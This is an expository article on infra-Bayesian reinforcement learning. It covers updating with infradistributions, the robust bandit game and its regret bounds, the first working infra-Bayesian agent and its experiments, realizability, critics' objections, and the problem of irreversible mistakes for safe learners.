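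### Why updating each member separately fails

It might seem natural to update a set by applying Bayes' theorem to each member. Diffractor and Vanessa show with a small game that this can make a learner abandon a good plan halfway through. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the learner sees the result and then says "heads" or "tails". The hypothesis allows two environments:

- COPY pays 1 if the learner says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
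- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 whatever the learner says if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, saying "tails" pays 1 and saying "heads" pays 0.

| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The other two plans that do not involve randomising have worst cases of 0.25 and 0, so the learner should plan to say "tails" every time.

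Now the coin lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so updating with Bayes' theorem changes neither of them. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" would earn the opposite. The worst case is 0 for either answer, so the learner no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The separate updates discard what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" has a worst case of 0.5, in agreement with the plan.

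An infradistribution keeps this information. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define it for finite problems as a set of pairs (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor, and b is an amount of reward carried over from branches that can no longer happen. The value of a reward function f under one pair is λE_μ[f] + b, and its value under the infradistribution is the lowest over all the pairs. When the learner observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

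(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λE_μ[reward in the cases that L rules out]).

The learner then rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. In the coin game, this leaves COPY with b = 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS with b = 0, so "heads" is worth 0 and "tails" is worth 0.5. If the set has only one pair, the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem.

Rectangular sets, like those for the windy grid, avoid the inconsistency without an offset. But making the coin game's set rectangular would require adding environments, such as one that acts like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails. This would lower the best guarantee from 0.5 to 0.25.

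### The robust bandit game

In a bandit problem, such as the one with the exploding machine, a learner repeatedly picks an arm and sees what happens. In the robust version, as Kosoy and Pathak define it, each hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) over the possible outcomes. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the list of hypotheses, the number of rounds T and the reward r(x, y) for each arm x and outcome y. At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h\* from the list without telling the learner. Each round then has four steps:

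1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can change its choice from round to round and react to everything that has happened. The guaranteed value of an arm is its expected reward under the worst distribution in h\*(x), and V\* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. The learner's regret is

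R_T = T V\* − expected total reward.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two corridors and receives a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives. Under the true hypothesis, a trip succeeds with probability at least 0.6 in the north corridor and at least 0.8 in the south corridor, so V\* is 0.8. If the robot's algorithm has regret of at most 10√T, its expected number of deliveries is at least 7,000 in 10,000 trips and at least 790,000 in a million. The guaranteed average approaches 0.8 per trip, even though the robot starts without being told which corridor is better.

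This is a lower standard than in most learning theory, which compares the learner with the best choice for the actual environment. Here the comparison is with someone who knows h\* but not what the adversary will do. Appel and Kosoy (2025) chose this standard in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* because, for some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They also note that several hypotheses may be true at once, and that low regret on all of them then means doing about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

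Pathak at first questioned the definition in a forum discussion. He had expected credal sets to express doubt about which ordinary environment was the real one, with regret measured in the usual way. He was told that this would not help if the real environment was missing from the class. Pathak conceded that he had forgotten the original goal, and later wrote the 2026 paper with Kosoy.

### From regret bounds to a fast learner

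Kosoy introduced the game in 2024 under the name "imprecise bandits" and proved that regret of order √T is possible for a large class of problems. Appel and Kosoy then developed a general theory in which an "arm" can be a whole policy for an episode and the "outcome" a full record of the episode, so the theory also covers robots that move through a series of states.

Their algorithm looks for decisions that either earn nearly as much as the plausible hypotheses predict or help to tell the hypotheses apart. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, it achieves regret of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is better when there are many episodes. For the linear problems that Kosoy had studied, the bound is now linear in the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of quadratic. However, these results only cover how much experience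 a learner needs, and the algorithm may take far too long to run.

Kosoy and Pathak found a case with a fast algorithm. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome y must satisfy:

C y + B x + d = 0.

The equations usually leave y unconstrained in some directions. For example, let the arm x be a number between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1. A hypothesis might require that y₁ average x/2 and restrict y₂ only by the disc. If the reward is y₁ + y₂, the best arm is x = 1. The average of y₁ is then 0.5 and the worst possible average of y₂ is about −0.87, so V\*, their sum, is about −0.37. A further condition excludes hypotheses whose solution sets only just touch the ball of outcomes.

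The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. This choice is optimistic because it ignores moves the adversary has not yet made. The learner then plays that arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

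Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them, and each adds the regret of at most one block of n rounds. In the other blocks, random noise adds regret of about 1/√n per round. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances these two sources and gives total regret of order T^(2/3). An improved version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, which reduces the regret to order √T. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. For a million rounds, the improvement reduces the main term from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

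The learner does not have to identify h\* completely. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner does no worse for not knowing about that freedom.

Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, instead of a ball.
- The equations may multiply the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis's parameters together.

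In all three cases, even a learner that knew h\* could not find the best arm quickly, unless every NP problem can be solved quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

The simplex matters because it is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as "arrives", "stalls" and "collides". The calculation may be easy with three outcomes, since NP-hardness is about how the time grows as the problem gets larger. But it could take too long for a safety model that tracks many outcomes, unless the model has some special structure. ARIA, whose proposed semantics also uses convex sets, helped to fund this research.

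### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corner points of its infradistribution, since these determine the worst case, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value. When they gave it a single pair (λμ, b), it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, as the theory predicts.

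Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a two-armed bandit whose reward probabilities could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, it earns 0.3 less per round than the better arm would. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and one that chose arm 1 could earn 0.5 less per round than the better arm would. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

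The infra-Bayesian agent learned nothing in this test. Even if arm 1 gave a higher reward in every round, the agent would stay with arm 2, because its only hypothesis allows the adversary to change arm 1 at any time. With a second hypothesis under which arm 1 always gives a reward of at least 0.6, the agent could have learned to rely on arm 1.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible $1 behind. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment does not react to the agent's policy in this way. The infra-Bayesian agent left the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the best policy, but it was given the rules and the accuracy in advance.

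The most informative experiment used a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, which was either right or badly wrong. "Greedy" agents always take the arm that looks best, while agents using Thompson sampling pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act as if it were true.

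| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
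| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. This was close to the largest possible regret of about 40, so the agent chose the worse arm nearly every time.

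This is good evidence that the method protects against a badly chosen prior. It does not test structural error, because every agent's hypotheses included the trap from the start. The mistaken Bayesians gave the correct hypothesis too little weight, whereas the engineers with the hidden coolant tank had left the correct hypothesis out of their model.

The agent also handles only stateless problems, in which a choice does not affect the situation in the next round. For example, it could choose between two corridors but not plan a route across the windy grid. Aryal and colleagues list problems with several steps, continuous states and large collections of hypotheses as future work.

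### What remains of realizability

Appel and Kosoy write that realizability becomes "much weaker and more realistic" in their framework, which is a fair description. Some hypothesis must still meet the condition that Kurečka and colleagues state for a robust Markov model, but designers no longer have to know in advance which of many sets is the right one.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion by learning how physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment later, without assuming anything about the driver. The paper's hypotheses are sets of possible outcomes without probabilities. A prediction is also a set, and it is correct if it includes what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, depending on the class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes in N predictions can be kept to a constant, grows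 roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N.

The paper explicitly assumes realizability and does not address the case where it fails. If a lorry hits the car from behind, the car may accelerate faster than any hypothesis allows, in which case the bound on mistakes no longer applies. The hypotheses can leave the driver unspecified because somebody recognised that the driver was unpredictable, but nobody made the same allowance for the lorry.

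One can always make realizability true by adding a hypothesis under which anything can happen, but this hypothesis guarantees very little. In the earlier example, a machine catches fire on use 10,001, when its hidden tank is empty. Suppose a safe use earns 1, a fire earns 0 and leaving the machine off earns 0.2. If a use can have any result, the best guaranteed value is 0.2 per round, from leaving the machine off. A learner that uses the machine every time earns 10,000 before the fire, about five times the guaranteed total. It therefore has no regret by this standard, even though the fire burns down the building.

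More specific hypotheses can give useful guarantees despite some structural errors. As with the robust Markov models, a missing influence or transition does not invalidate the guarantee if the sets in the true hypothesis allow for it. Hidden causes like those in the hospital's records matter less because the learner chooses its own actions.

All the hypotheses share one list of outcomes and one reward function, which the learner knows from the start, so an outcome missing from the list stays missing. Richer data alone would not fix this. Suppose the outcomes were camera images that showed any smoke from the robot's battery, but the reward still depended only on whether the parcel arrived. A robot that delivered every parcel while filling the corridor with smoke would have no regret.

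### Objections and replies

A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that learners need to worry about worlds more complex than themselves. In the commenter's example, an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group of points with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a learner can tell which one the function gives by querying a single network in which every point is connected to every other. The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It argued that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe.

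*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* raises the more serious problem that a learner with low regret can still behave foolishly when events are better than the worst case. Suppose an agent loses 10 whenever it observes a 1, and loses another 1 whenever it takes a pointless action. Its actions do not affect the observations. The agent has a habit of taking the pointless action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, so it loses an average of 6 per step during that time. But an adversary who could make the observations alternate would instead make them all 1s, and the agent would lose 10 per step. The habit therefore hardly affects the worst case, and a regret bound does not rule it out.

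Better partial hypotheses can rule out some such habits. Suppose the habit appears instead when the 1s occur exactly at the square-free positions, those whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. About 61 per cent of positions are square-free. Under the hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0", an adversary can make at most 67 per cent of the bits 1s. Choosing the square-free pattern instead would lower the agent's loss by about 0.6 per step, but the habit would raise it by 1. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis therefore cannot have the habit, although the hypothesis describes the pattern only in part.

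The critic concluded that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical theory but would probably need a very broad class of detailed hypotheses, and doubted that theory could show which classes are both broad enough and practical. Kosoy replied that it is natural to assume a rich but manageable prior exists, because simple algorithms such as deep learning work well in many different fields, and there is probably a mathematical reason for this. It is plausible that such a prior exists, but a safety guarantee would need the prior itself.

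The critic also imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. If unexplained good things then happen elsewhere, the regret bound no longer guarantees that the agent will leave the stove alone. Kosoy answered that such an agent would be exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances for no obvious reason, and that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. The critic replied that the agent had already finished exploring the stove.

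Kosoy then proposed a stricter requirement that might exclude the behaviour, but withdrew it after finding that two hypotheses could both be true even though no single policy was best for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be certain that doing so has no benefit.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

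Occasional exploration is acceptable if the harm it causes can be reversed. A regret bound limits the total loss over T rounds but does not restrict when the losses occur. If the bound is 10√T and each reward lies between 0 and 1, it allows the equivalent of 10,000 complete failures in a million rounds, all of which could come at the beginning. A larger penalty for serious accidents does not solve this, because the bound grows with the range of possible rewards.

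Some mistakes also make later learning useless. The critic's post describes two possible environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the best possible result forever and any other move leads to the worst. In the other, the consequences are reversed. No policy has low regret in both, because the first move fixes the outcome and the agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in. The post treats such traps as a separate open problem that infra-Bayesianism is not meant to solve. The infra-Bayesian learnability theorem for environments with several states excludes traps by requiring that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does, which rules out cases like a robot that cannot get back up the stairs.

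To use these algorithms safely, designers therefore have to remove irreversible actions before learning begins. For the delivery robot, they could put a gate across the stairs or use a verified backup controller that takes over near the stairs. Either measure needs a safety argument that holds from the first trip, before the robot has learned anything. The regret bound can then describe how well the robot will learn to deliver parcels while the gate or controller keeps it off the stairs.
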